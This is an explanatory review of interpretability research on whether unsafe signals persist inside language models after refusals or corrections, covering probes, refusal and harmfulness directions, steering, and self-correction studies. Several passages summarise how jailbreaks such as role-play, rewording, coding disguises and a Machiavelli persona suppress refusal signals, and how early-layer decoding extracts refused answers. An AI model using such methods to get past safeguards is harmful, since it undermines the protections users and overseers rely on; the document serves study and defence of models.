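# Unsafe signals that remain inside a language model after a refusal or a correction

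## How a model's internal state is read, and what counts as a return to safe

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to correct an answer that has gone wrong. After a refusal or a correction, the text is safe, but the numbers the network computes as it produces that text may still differ from those it computes in a conversation where nobody asked for anything harmful. Researchers measure this difference, hoping it will warn of failures that the text doesn't reveal. Whether it can depends on what the difference consists of, which is harder to establish than its size.

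### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that researchers often use for this kind of work, has 28 layers. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the next token according to these scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers for one token at one layer.

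Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this process in terms that are now common. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: it reads from the streams of other tokens and writes the result into the stream of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token by itself. If x is the stream that enters a layer, a the vector that attention adds and m the vector that the MLP adds, then

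stream after the layer = x + a + m

Each layer only adds to the stream, so what it writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. "Residual" refers to this running sum, not to what remains after a refusal.

In the models that power chatbots, attention is causal, which means that each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Adding text at the end therefore does not change the states of earlier tokens. This lets the software that runs these models save what attention needs from earlier tokens in a store, the KV cache, and read from it at every new token. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, tested this with the model Qwen3-4B. The model produced the same 24 tokens whether it continued from a saved cache or read the document from scratch, and its scores for the next token differed by at most 0.02, which is about what rounding in the hardware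 produces. *InferScale* (2026) states the conditions formally: both runs must use the same weights, token positions and attention rules. The earlier text must also stay the same, so if someone edits or deletes the harmful request, the model has to recompute the states of all later tokens.

A model therefore cannot change its activations at earlier tokens. Its activations at the word "bomb" are the same after the refusal as before it, and later tokens can attend to them for as long as the request stays in the conversation. "Returning to safe" can only describe new tokens, and it means that the states at those tokens come to resemble a matched clean baseline, which is the same measurement in a comparable conversation that never contained the harmful request or the error. How closely they resemble it depends on how much of the old signal attention carries forward.

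### Directions, projections and probes

An activation contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and researchers do not expect any single number to stand for danger. They look for a direction, a vector along which two classes of text differ. The standard recipe is the difference of means:

v = (mean activation over harmful requests) − (mean activation over harmless requests)

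All activations come from the same layer and token position. Because v is calculated only by subtraction, it includes every average difference between the two sets. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 harmful prompts from one dataset and 300 harmless ones from another. If the harmful prompts in such a pairing are also shorter or blunter, v includes those differences as well as the difference in harmfulness.

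To score a new activation h, one projects it onto the direction:

s(h) = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A higher score means the activation lies further towards the harmful side. Some researchers also divide by the length of h, which gives the cosine, a number between −1 and 1.

Reading a model's internal state still requires choosing a layer and a token position, and a choice that suits one model may not suit a similar one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied twelve models made with the same data recipe, from three base models with four random seeds each for the later training. No combination of layer and position passed the filters for a good refusal direction in more than five of the twelve. Scores from two models are therefore hard to compare, even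 when the models are closely related.

A probe is a small classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. In the linear form that Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p is near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for harmless ones. Since training searches for whatever separates the two classes best, a probe often separates them better than a difference of means does. It is also more exposed to accidental cues in the examples.

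Researchers usually grade a direction or a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. In an invented example, two harmful prompts score 3.0 and 1.0, and two harmless ones score 1.5 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The result depends on which two groups the researcher compares. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a probe in AI agents that operate a computer almost perfectly separated clean screens from screens with a visible planted instruction. Follow-up controls showed that the scores were consistent with the probe detecting the presence, density or template of overlaid text, rather than anything malicious.

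A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few components from a very large set. It does not start from a set of harmful and harmless examples. Researchers name each component, or feature, by inspecting the texts on which it is active. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used these features to study eleven categories of refusal. It found a core of features that the categories share, and other features that are specific to a category and shape the style of the refusal.

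Vocabulary readouts translate an activation into words. The logit lens applies the model's last step, the conversion into token scores, to a state from an earlier layer. In early layers the result is often unreadable because the information is not yet in the format that the last step requires. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, corrects for this. It uses one matrix per layer, computed by measuring how a small change in an activation shifts the final-layer states at the same token and all later ones, then averaging this effect over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by the matrix and then applying the last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The list can only contain concepts that fit into a single token, and in roughly the first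 third of the layers it is mostly noise. Weng and colleagues reduce a simpler readout to one number for refusal, the combined score of words typical of refusing minus that of words typical of complying.

### The leftover signal

The leftover signal is the part of an unsafe internal reading that remains after a refusal or correction, measured against the matched clean baseline. As a share of the original rise, it is

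share remaining = (after − baseline) / (peak − baseline)

In an example with invented numbers, the projection onto a harmfulness direction is 0.2 in the clean conversation, 3.0 at the end of the harmful request and 1.6 after the refusal. The fraction of the signal that remains is (1.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 1.4 / 2.8, or 50%.

The share depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.2 and the other two numbers unchanged, it falls to 0.4 / 1.8, or 22%. A projection has no natural zero, so a raw score of 1.6 can't be interpreted without the scores of harmless conversations for comparison. Activations also differ between token positions for reasons unrelated to harm, so the peak and the later score strictly each need a baseline from their own position. The example assumes that both baselines are 0.2.

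The percentage also depends on the scale of the scores. If the three numbers were inputs to a probe's σ, the probabilities would be about 0.55, 0.95 and 0.83, and the same calculation would give 70% instead of 50%, even though the model's internal state is the same. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same kind of score.

Fitting a new probe at every stage of the conversation can also mislead, because the probe then changes along with the internal state it measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions, and reporting its results beside those of the refitted probes, before interpreting any difference as a change in the model.

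Choosing a comparable conversation is partly a matter of judgement. A chat about cake contains nothing unsafe, but it also contains no refusal, and later tokens attend to the words of a refusal. A closer but still imperfect comparison is a chat in which the model declines a harmless request because it lacks some ability. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Even with this comparison, then, a leftover signal could in principle reflect only that the model has just written a safety refusal.

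### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

The result also depends on which direction one projects the activations onto. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a refusal direction in chat models. Removing it from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Others often used the same direction to measure harm, assuming that a model refuses what it represents as harmful.

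Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second position comes slightly later because the chat format adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. These tokens had attracted attention because a model may stop refusing the same prompt when they are missing.

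The test used four groups of instructions: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it wrongly accepted, and harmless ones that it wrongly refused. The two groups of mistakes help show whether the activations track harmfulness or refusal, because in the other two groups every harmful instruction was refused and every harmless one was accepted. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, with wrongly accepted harmful requests close to the refused harmful ones and wrongly refused harmless requests close to the accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

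Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of only about 0.1. But adding either one while the model processes a harmless instruction makes it refuse, so we cannot tell from refusal rates alone that the two directions have different functions.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what the model had to answer. After the instruction, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answers "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answers "Certainly"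 without steering. They report that this changes to "No" when they steer against the harmfulness direction, and also when they add the refusal direction.

The last of these results is odd if taken literally, because the model denies that a bomb could cause harm. It makes sense if the refusal direction mainly promotes the words of a refusal, whatever the question. But "No" is a plain answer here, and the model has not declined anything, which limits what the experiment shows about refusal. This matters less for the claim about harmfulness, which rests on the flip from "No" to "Certainly" in a setting where refusing and judging something harmful call for opposite words.

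Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The refusal signal was low overall on these prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses the harmfulness signal and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model made for filtering. On prompts that use persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, their detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

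Only some attacks leave the harm signal intact. Chua and colleagues, who later trained models to raise both signals together, found the two directions again in five model families, but they also found attacks that hide the harm itself. A role-play attack lowered only the refusal signal. An attack that rewrites the request in milder terms left the refusal signal intact but pushed the harm signal below zero, and one that disguises the request as a coding task suppressed both. The harm signal then reappeared while the model was writing its answer, strongly for the rewritten requests and more weakly for the coding tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are tightly coupled in the middle layers and separate only in the late ones, so a score from a middle layer may mix them.

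These findings change how to interpret the invented value of 1.6, because a strong harm signal during or after a refusal may be what caused the refusal. The steering results support this, since raising the signal on harmless instructions made models refuse them. Weng and colleagues found that in six reasoning models, harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning before the answer, while the strong push towards refusal words appeared only where the answer began. When they altered attention outputs in earlier layers, the refusal score at the end shifted, and much of that shift disappeared once they restored the later MLP outputs to their original values. This is consistent with the network first representing harm and then converting that signal into a refusal, but it doesn't prove it, because altering attention changes more than the harm signal.

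If that is right, a leftover signal of zero would not be reassuring by itself. Suppose a user whose request was just refused writes "fine, then only the second step". The new message is dangerous only in light of the earlier request, and the model can treat it as dangerous only if some information about that request reaches the new tokens. A high harm signal does not guarantee a refusal either, because in some successful jailbreaks the signal is high and the model still complies.

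### Recognition, exposure and disposition

A leftover signal can mean that the model recognises danger, that dangerous text is still in its context, or that the model has become more likely to act unsafely. More than one of these can be true of the same conversation, but each requires different evidence and a different response.

Recognition here has a functional meaning: the model's activations represent the request as harmful, and the rest of the network can use that representation. A signal that reflects recognition should track harm rather than wording, so a harmless question full of alarming words should score low and a harmful question in polite language should score high. Changing the signal should also change the model's answers about harm, as it did in the experiment with "Certainly" and "No". Even a direction that passes these tests while a model judges a text may not be active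 while the model acts. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a direction that tracked whether models were labelling a response as deceptive, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. The paper also looked for this direction while the models were writing deceptive responses, and it does not claim that recognition is present there.

The score may rise merely from exposure. Attention carries traces of harmful or injected content forward through the context, which raises the score whatever the model does with that content. The score would probably also rise when the model translates a threatening letter or summarises a crime report. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two published deception probes on text that was written to be honest but recited or role-played falsehoods, and the probes produced false positives. Comparing texts with similar content but different degrees of harm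 separates exposure from recognition. Deleting the harmful turn and recomputing the states would not, because exposure and recognition both depend on the text being there.

A leftover unsafe signal would justify alarm if it showed that the model is disposed to act unsafely. Comparing harmful conversations with clean ones cannot show this, because exposure to harmful content is enough to tell them apart. The comparison must be among conversations that contain the same kind of harmful content and have all been safe so far. If the signal was already higher in those that later go wrong, it carries information about what the model will do. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents, between injected content in the context and the model's own later unsafe action. A classifier that reads only the visible text should run on the same conversations. If it predicts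 the failures equally well, the internal signal may still be real, but it does not improve the prediction.

Prediction also doesn't show whether the signal causes the failure or only accompanies it. Testing that requires changing the signal. Suppose an experimenter reduces the signal that remains after a refusal, and the user then asks again. If the signal was the recognition of an unsafe request that led the model to refuse, the model should comply more often. If it was a disposition to act unsafely, the model should comply less often. If it only marked that the model had been exposed to unsafe content, the model should comply about as often as before.

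## Measurements taken before and after a correction

All of this assumes that some signal remains once the text is safe. The most direct test would be to let a model refuse a harmful request, have the user move on to harmless subjects, and measure activations along one fixed harmfulness direction at every later turn, comparing them with those from a matched clean conversation. No published study appears to have run this test. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) measured harmfulness directions at early, middle and late stages of attacks on three models and found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart, but they did not compare the models' states before and after a refusal.

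The studies that measure the same quantity before and after a correction concern factuality, topic drift and toxicity. In these studies, a model starts treating false claims as true, strays from the question, or writes toxic or stereotyped text, and then its text improves. The results suggest how far activations return to their earlier state, but activations related to harm may behave differently. Corrections made by further training are a separate problem, because the measurements before and after come from two different sets of weights. Recovery from a user's pressure to accept a wrong answer is also a separate problem. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured this recovery in the model's answers rather than in its activations.

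### How a conversation reverses a reading of factuality

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked which answers a model represents as factual while a conversation goes on. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at that final word. A probe trained on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They then applied the frozen probe to other questions at different points in a conversation and summarised the result as a margin:

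margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it adds −3. A margin of zero means the probe does not separate true answers from false ones overall. A negative margin is worse than chance, because the probe tends to rank the false answers higher. The baseline uses the same questions with no conversation before them.

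A warm-up experiment showed how easily such a probe can mislead. Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the readings of a probe trained only on plain prompts also reversed. That probe may have tracked the answer the situation called for, which is usually the true one. For the later experiments, they therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training examples, labelled by what is actually true, so that the probe had to rely on a signal that stayed the same when the model's behaviour reversed.

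This sturdier probe's readings also reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's turns begin with a description of the spiritual power of chakras and end with a claim to be a god. Without this conversation, Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly. After it, Gemma answered none correctly, and the margin on these questions was negative. The margin on general questions stayed roughly the same, and accuracy on them was still 95%. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, though the correct answers there are more open to dispute.

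Gemma had not written either conversation; the researchers replayed existing scripts as though it had. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the readings shifted in much the same way, so the shift does not depend on whether the model produced the claims. Two science fiction stories, which the user had requested as stories, changed the margin much less, so content alone does not explain the shift either. It seems to depend on the role the conversation gives the model, which makes this a form of exposure in which the framing of the text matters more than its claims.

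### One turn of self-criticism

Lampinen and colleagues then added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to review the conversation and report anything problematic. The model replies that its earlier answers reinforced misleading ideas, and it cites examples. After this reply, the margin on the chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero, meaning that the probe still tended to rank the model's misleading claims above the true answers.

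This is close to a case in which a correction restores the text but only partly restores the internal reading. The chakra conversation had barely changed the margin on the general questions, but the critique lowered that margin too, so it is less clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the earlier conversation. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggest that playing the critic may make the model less confident in its next answers. If so, the empty prompt is the wrong baseline for the final reading. A better baseline would be an ordinary conversation followed by the same evaluation exchange, and the leftover signal might be smaller by that comparison.

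The meaning of the probe reading also depends on what the model would have answered at that point. Lampinen and colleagues report 94.8% accuracy on the general questions after the critique, but give no such figure for the chakra questions. If Gemma still answered those wrongly, the probe agreed with its behaviour, and the model had corrected itself only in the critique. If its answers were right again while the probe reading was still wrong, the result would be more interesting for monitoring.

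Readings can also reverse within a few messages. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the factuality reading began to swing back and forth with each change of speaker. The researchers interpret both this and the partial recovery as effects of role-play, and don't think a lasting change in what the model knows is needed to explain them. On this view, the critique shifted the reading because it gave the model a new role. Another message could presumably shift it again, so a return to baseline is weak evidence that the reading will stay there.

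They froze the probe, but that doesn't guarantee that the direction keeps its meaning. In another experiment, they fitted a direction at the token just before the answer and steered along it. With no conversation in the context, this made the model more likely to answer as if every statement in the questions were true. The same steering had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation and roughly the original effect after the consciousness conversation. This experiment used different activations from those used to compute the margin, so the result doesn't apply directly to the margin. Still, a negative margin could partly reflect a change in how the model encodes factuality, and not only a change in which claims it treats as true.

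The evidence comes from a small number of conversations, and the critique comes from only one. The shifts also seem to depend on model size. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

### Features that stay active after a restart

A model can also correct itself in the middle of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models 38 everyday questions and steered them off topic by adding the vector of an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature to the activations at every token of the answer. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again. In one example, steering with a feature for body positions made the model answer a question about calculating probability by discussing standing, sitting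 and lying down. Its second attempt explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

The model made such a restart in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Each of the four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, the models made no restarts in a total of 7,892 trials.

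To find features involved in these restarts, McKenzie and colleagues took normal answers from the model, paired them with either the right question or a wrong one, and searched for features whose activity differed between the two. This gave 26 features. They measured the average activity of these features in 146 successful corrections, and used as a baseline 50 answers that were right at the first attempt. The average was 0.0027 in the baseline and 0.0119 during the off-topic text, or 4.4 times as high. After the correction it was 0.0058, which is still 2.1 times the baseline. The share of the original rise that remained is

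(0.0058 − 0.0027) / (0.0119 − 0.0027) = 0.0031 / 0.0092, or about 34%

The experimenters left the steering on after the correction, so it was still pushing the model off topic when they took the later reading. That reading is therefore not good evidence that a third of the error remained inside the model. In an ordinary chat, nothing adds a new disturbance at every token after a correction.

The features may also have been responding to the error without helping to produce it. For example, a feature that becomes active when an answer doesn't fit the question should be active during the off-topic text. It may well stay active afterwards, since that text is still in the context and the steering continues. Its activity would then mean that the network has detected the mismatch, and a model in which the feature is highly active could be less likely to drift off topic again than one in which it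 is less active.

An intervention gives some evidence that the 26 features contribute to making the correction. Setting them all to zero reduced the share of answers in which the model restarted from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity did not lower either rate. The average score of first attempts hardly changed, from 26.3 to 27.4 out of 100, though it should have improved noticeably if the features had carried a tendency to go off topic.

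The evidence is too weak to call these 26 features error detectors. Only about half were clearly more active during off-topic text, and many have automatically generated labels that concern formatting or document structure. McKenzie and colleagues first called them "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after reviewers objected. On 20 new questions, switching off the features that were more active during off-topic text reduced successful corrections, but so did switching off those that were more active during on-topic text. The counts were also small. Out of about 240 answers in each condition, there were a dozen successful corrections without the intervention and seven to nine with it.

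The figures for individual features also affect how the 34% should be interpreted. The two features most active during the off-topic text fell steeply after the correction, from 0.055 to 0.007 and from 0.045 to 0.005. More than half of the remaining average came from five other features, none of which had been significantly more active before the correction than after it. Two of those five have labels that mention backtracking and the need to correct or clarify something, so some of the apparent leftover signal may simply reflect that the model was writing a corrected answer. An average over many features can hide the replacement of some active features by others, and so could a single projection.

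### What the visible text explains

McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the restart depends on the model's internal state or only on the words already written. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers produced under steering and, with steering turned off, used them as a prefill, an opening the model must continue as its own answer. The model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 2% to 3% when it answered the same questions under steering. About 95% of the corrections made without steering improved the answer, compared with about half of those made under steering.

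Reading the off-topic words is therefore enough to trigger a restart. This doesn't require a separate internal mechanism that detects the steering, and continued steering seems to make the model both less likely to correct itself and worse at doing so. This strengthens the case for exposure as an explanation of leftover signals, because if text in the context can trigger the correction, it can probably also keep the related features active afterward.

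The researchers conclude that recent on-topic words account for roughly half of the improvement in relevance after a correction. With steering on and no opening, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance. With steering on and a clean, on-topic opening as long as the corrected text, they scored 30.4. The text that the model wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the improvement comes from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that resists the steering. The comparison probably overstates this remaining half, because it uses 447 episodes in which the correction had succeeded, while the continuations of the clean openings were not selected for success.

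### Better answers with nearly unchanged activations

Older work on toxicity and stereotypes seemed to show an even larger gap between text and activations. In moral self-correction, a user asks a model to make sure that its answer is harmless or unbiased, without telling it what is wrong, and the answer often improves. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, examined what this does inside Mistral 7B, a small open model without safety training. They repeated the instruction for up to ten rounds when the model had to continue a text without toxicity, and for five when it answered multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The baseline was the same task without the instruction.

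For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier on a separate set of comments and measured the angle between the model's activations and the classifier's direction. They used a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 is a right angle and lower values are less toxic. From the layer at which the rounds began to differ, the worst value was about 1.03 and the best about 0.98. The gap was similarly small in the multiple-choice tasks, where they used the activations of biased statements as the direction. The answers had improved even though these measurements barely changed, and they proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, a shortcut that improves the wording but leaves the immoral content in the hidden states.

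The early layers showed no clear difference between the baseline and the corrected rounds. The readings separated from layer 15 onwards in the multiple-choice tasks, and only from layer 23 in the toxicity task. The attention output added to the stream became less immoral from round to round in all the tasks. In the multiple-choice tasks, however, the MLP output became more immoral, and by the second round it was worse than the baseline. A single reading of the whole stream adds these opposing changes together, so it can change little even when the attention and MLP outputs change a lot.

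It is hard to tell whether a change of 0.05 is small. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are usually almost perpendicular, so values close to 1 are normal on this scale. To judge the size of the change, one would need to know how far apart clearly toxic and clearly harmless texts lie. Liu and colleagues instead compared the readings with a cosine of −1, the most extreme value possible. When they put the correct answer into the instruction, the model answered every question correctly, but the cosine with the biased statements did not reach −1, and they took this to mean that immorality remained. A cosine of −1 would require activations that point in exactly the opposite direction, which is not a realistic standard for a clean text. Small differences can also be informative. In their data, a classifier used the change in the readings between two instructions to predict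 whether the second would fix an answer that the first had got wrong, and it was right in 88% to 98% of cases.

The model's answers are better evidence that the correction was superficial. In 87% of 300 sampled toxicity prompts, the model tended to repeat the toxic phrase from its first answer and add harmless sentences after it. In one example, the first answer quotes a goalkeeper's insult to the opposing team. The second repeats the insult and adds that the goalkeeper has apologised, and the third adds a comment on the consequences. A reading that stays somewhat toxic is accurate because the toxic words are still in the answer, so it does not reveal a hidden state that conflicts with the text.

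In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) returned to the question of why the answers nevertheless improve and then settle. They tested Zephyr-7B, a descendant of the Mistral model. Multiple-choice answers typically stopped improving after the first round, and toxicity levelled off after about six. They propose that each repetition of the instruction activates a moral concept, which makes the model less uncertain. They measured the concept's activation with the same kind of toxicity probe, and uncertainty by how much the model's possible answers vary in meaning. On this account, the answers stabilise as that variation shrinks, even if the probe's reading has moved only a little. The change in the reading between two rounds predicted whether uncertainty had fallen with 83% accuracy. This correlation supports their explanation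 but doesn't show that the concept causes the drop in uncertainty.

They also inserted immoral instructions into rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral conversation. The reading immediately became significantly more toxic, regardless of what came in the earlier rounds. This shows that the state reverses easily, although the paper uses the word "irreversibility" to describe how the concept stays moral as long as the instructions do. As in the two-sided argument about consciousness, the reading closely follows the most recent turn, and several rounds of correction offer little protection against the next instruction.

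In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of prompts and compared the resulting activations with those from the undamaged prompts. In small models trained on number sequences, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations predicted whether the model would still answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. In five pretrained language models, probes that used the whole activation captured information that the cosine missed. These experiments don't include a correction, since the prompts are damaged from the start, but unlike the toxicity studies, they include a clean run of the same prompt for comparison. The results suggest that in larger models, a single measure of distance may not be enough to show whether the model has recovered.

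### Turns that follow a refusal

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following a model's activations after a refusal. It examines whether models repeat their own earlier behaviour in a conversation, including refusals and factual errors. The researchers used three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, and arranged questions so that each resembled the one before. They averaged the activations at the first token of each answer, separately for refusals and for answers without a refusal. The angle between the two averages shows how far a model's activations would turn if it switched completely from one to the other.

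When a model went from refusing to answering, its activations shifted 94% of the way in one set of questions and 81% in the other. When it went from a factual error to a correct answer, they shifted only 63% and 48% of the way, though these figures varied widely. The activations thus kept a trace of the previous turn, and the trace was smaller after a refusal than after an error. The trace after a refusal reflected refusing rather than harm. The study did not measure a harmfulness direction, so the harm signal could have behaved quite differently over the same turns.

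The three models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal and 30% to 33% of the time after an answer, a difference of 57 to 59 percentage points. Much of this could reflect the order of the questions, since a question that resembles a harmful one is often harmful too. Simhi and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-3.1-8B by keeping the question the same and varying what the model had done just before. The difference shrank to 17 points in one set of questions and 5 in the other. The questions in these sets had followed both refusals and answers, so the results are not strictly comparable with the raw figures, but they suggest that the conversation's history has a much smaller effect than the raw figures imply. The carryover from one turn to the next largely disappeared in conversations with shuffled topics.

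The same caution applies to the incomplete turns. A model is most likely to switch between refusing and answering when a question is borderline, and the activations for a borderline question may lie between the two averages even when it opens the conversation. Asking each question again in a fresh conversation would show how much of the missing 6% to 19% is due to the earlier refusal.

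## What probes find behind a refusal, and what they may be reading instead

The experiments on corrections scored how false, toxic or off-topic an activation was. Other researchers have tried to recover the content that a model withholds, such as a number it declines to give. If they succeed, the refusal has changed the model's output but left the content inside the model. The presence of that content alone does not make the model's state unsafe, and a probe that seems to detect harm may instead be detecting something that usually accompanies it.

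### Decoding an answer that the model declines to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three small chat models for figures that such models tend to refuse to give, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The questions covered countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. Many of them have no reliable answer, but the researchers only wanted to predict the number each model would give if it did answer.

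To obtain those numbers they used two jailbreaks. One placed five worked examples before the question, and the other told the model to play Machiavelli, who had created an unfiltered character. In a separate run they gave the model only the sentence "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and saved the activation h at the last token of every layer. A linear probe then learned to predict the jailbroken number y from h. It used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

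sum over the training examples of (y − w · h)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. The researchers tested the probe on names that were not in its training data and measured the Pearson correlation between its predictions and the model's answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

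The correlation exceeded 0.8 across the models for the average IQ of countries. It was around 0.7 for most attributes of occupations in the largest model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and sometimes above 0.9. The two smaller models did significantly worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Political figures and invented names were much harder to predict. These correlations all come from whichever layer did best on the test data, which inflates them somewhat.

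The sentence in the second run doesn't mention IQ or drugs, so the probe cannot have found the attribute in the wording. But a model associates a country's name with a lot of other information. If the model's IQ figures roughly follow national income, a probe could predict them from a representation of income. The probe would then have found something that correlates with the refused answer, not necessarily the answer itself.

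Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, the versions that exist before developers train them to chat and refuse. A base model answers such questions directly, so this needed no jailbreak. These probes often predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers from its activations, without retraining, about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They transferred best for countries and often failed for political figures and invented names. Where they transfer, training the model to refuse has left the underlying representation largely in place.

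The same seems to hold for representations of harm. Tsatsos (2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two models derived from each, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by at most about 0.05. In the models trained on written reasoning, directions unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts. Developers' training seems to leave many representations usable, so their survival is weak evidence about refusals in particular.

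Shrivastava and Holtzman wanted to know whether the model uses the decoded values when it is not asked for them directly. They had it compare up to 15,000 random pairs from each group, for example by asking which of two countries has more income inequality. They summarised its choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a strength βᵢ such that

probability that i ranks above j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

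In the larger Gemma model, the rank correlation between these strengths and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for the IQ and the share of women in different occupations. The researchers conclude that the model actively uses this information. The test is more direct than it sounds, though, because each comparison names the attribute, and the models usually refused the comparisons too until jailbroken. Two jailbroken answers to closely related questions agreed with each other. The researchers did not test the more worrying case, in which a model steers someone in a "low-IQ" occupation towards easier subjects, and offer it only as an illustration.

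The probe shows that knowledge survives in the model's weights and becomes active when a name appears, whether or not anyone has asked for it. The activations come from a harmless sentence with no refusal before it, so these results also do not measure a signal left over from a refusal. A matched clean conversation that mentions the same country would contain the same information, so subtracting that baseline should remove it.

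### Harmful answers from earlier layers

*Who's asking?*, a 2024 paper by Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, reported that harmful content can persist inside a model that gives a safe answer. The researchers tested Llama 2 13B chat, which has 40 layers, on 100 harmful requests. Llama refused the original requests, so another model rewrote them to sound less obviously harmful, and Llama answered 39% of the rewritten ones. The researchers then used a method called early decoding, in which they took the activation at the end of the prompt from an earlier layer and passed it directly to the final layer. They obtained answers to 56% of the requests this way from layers after the thirteenth. They concluded that harmful information is often present in earlier layers and that safeguards act later.

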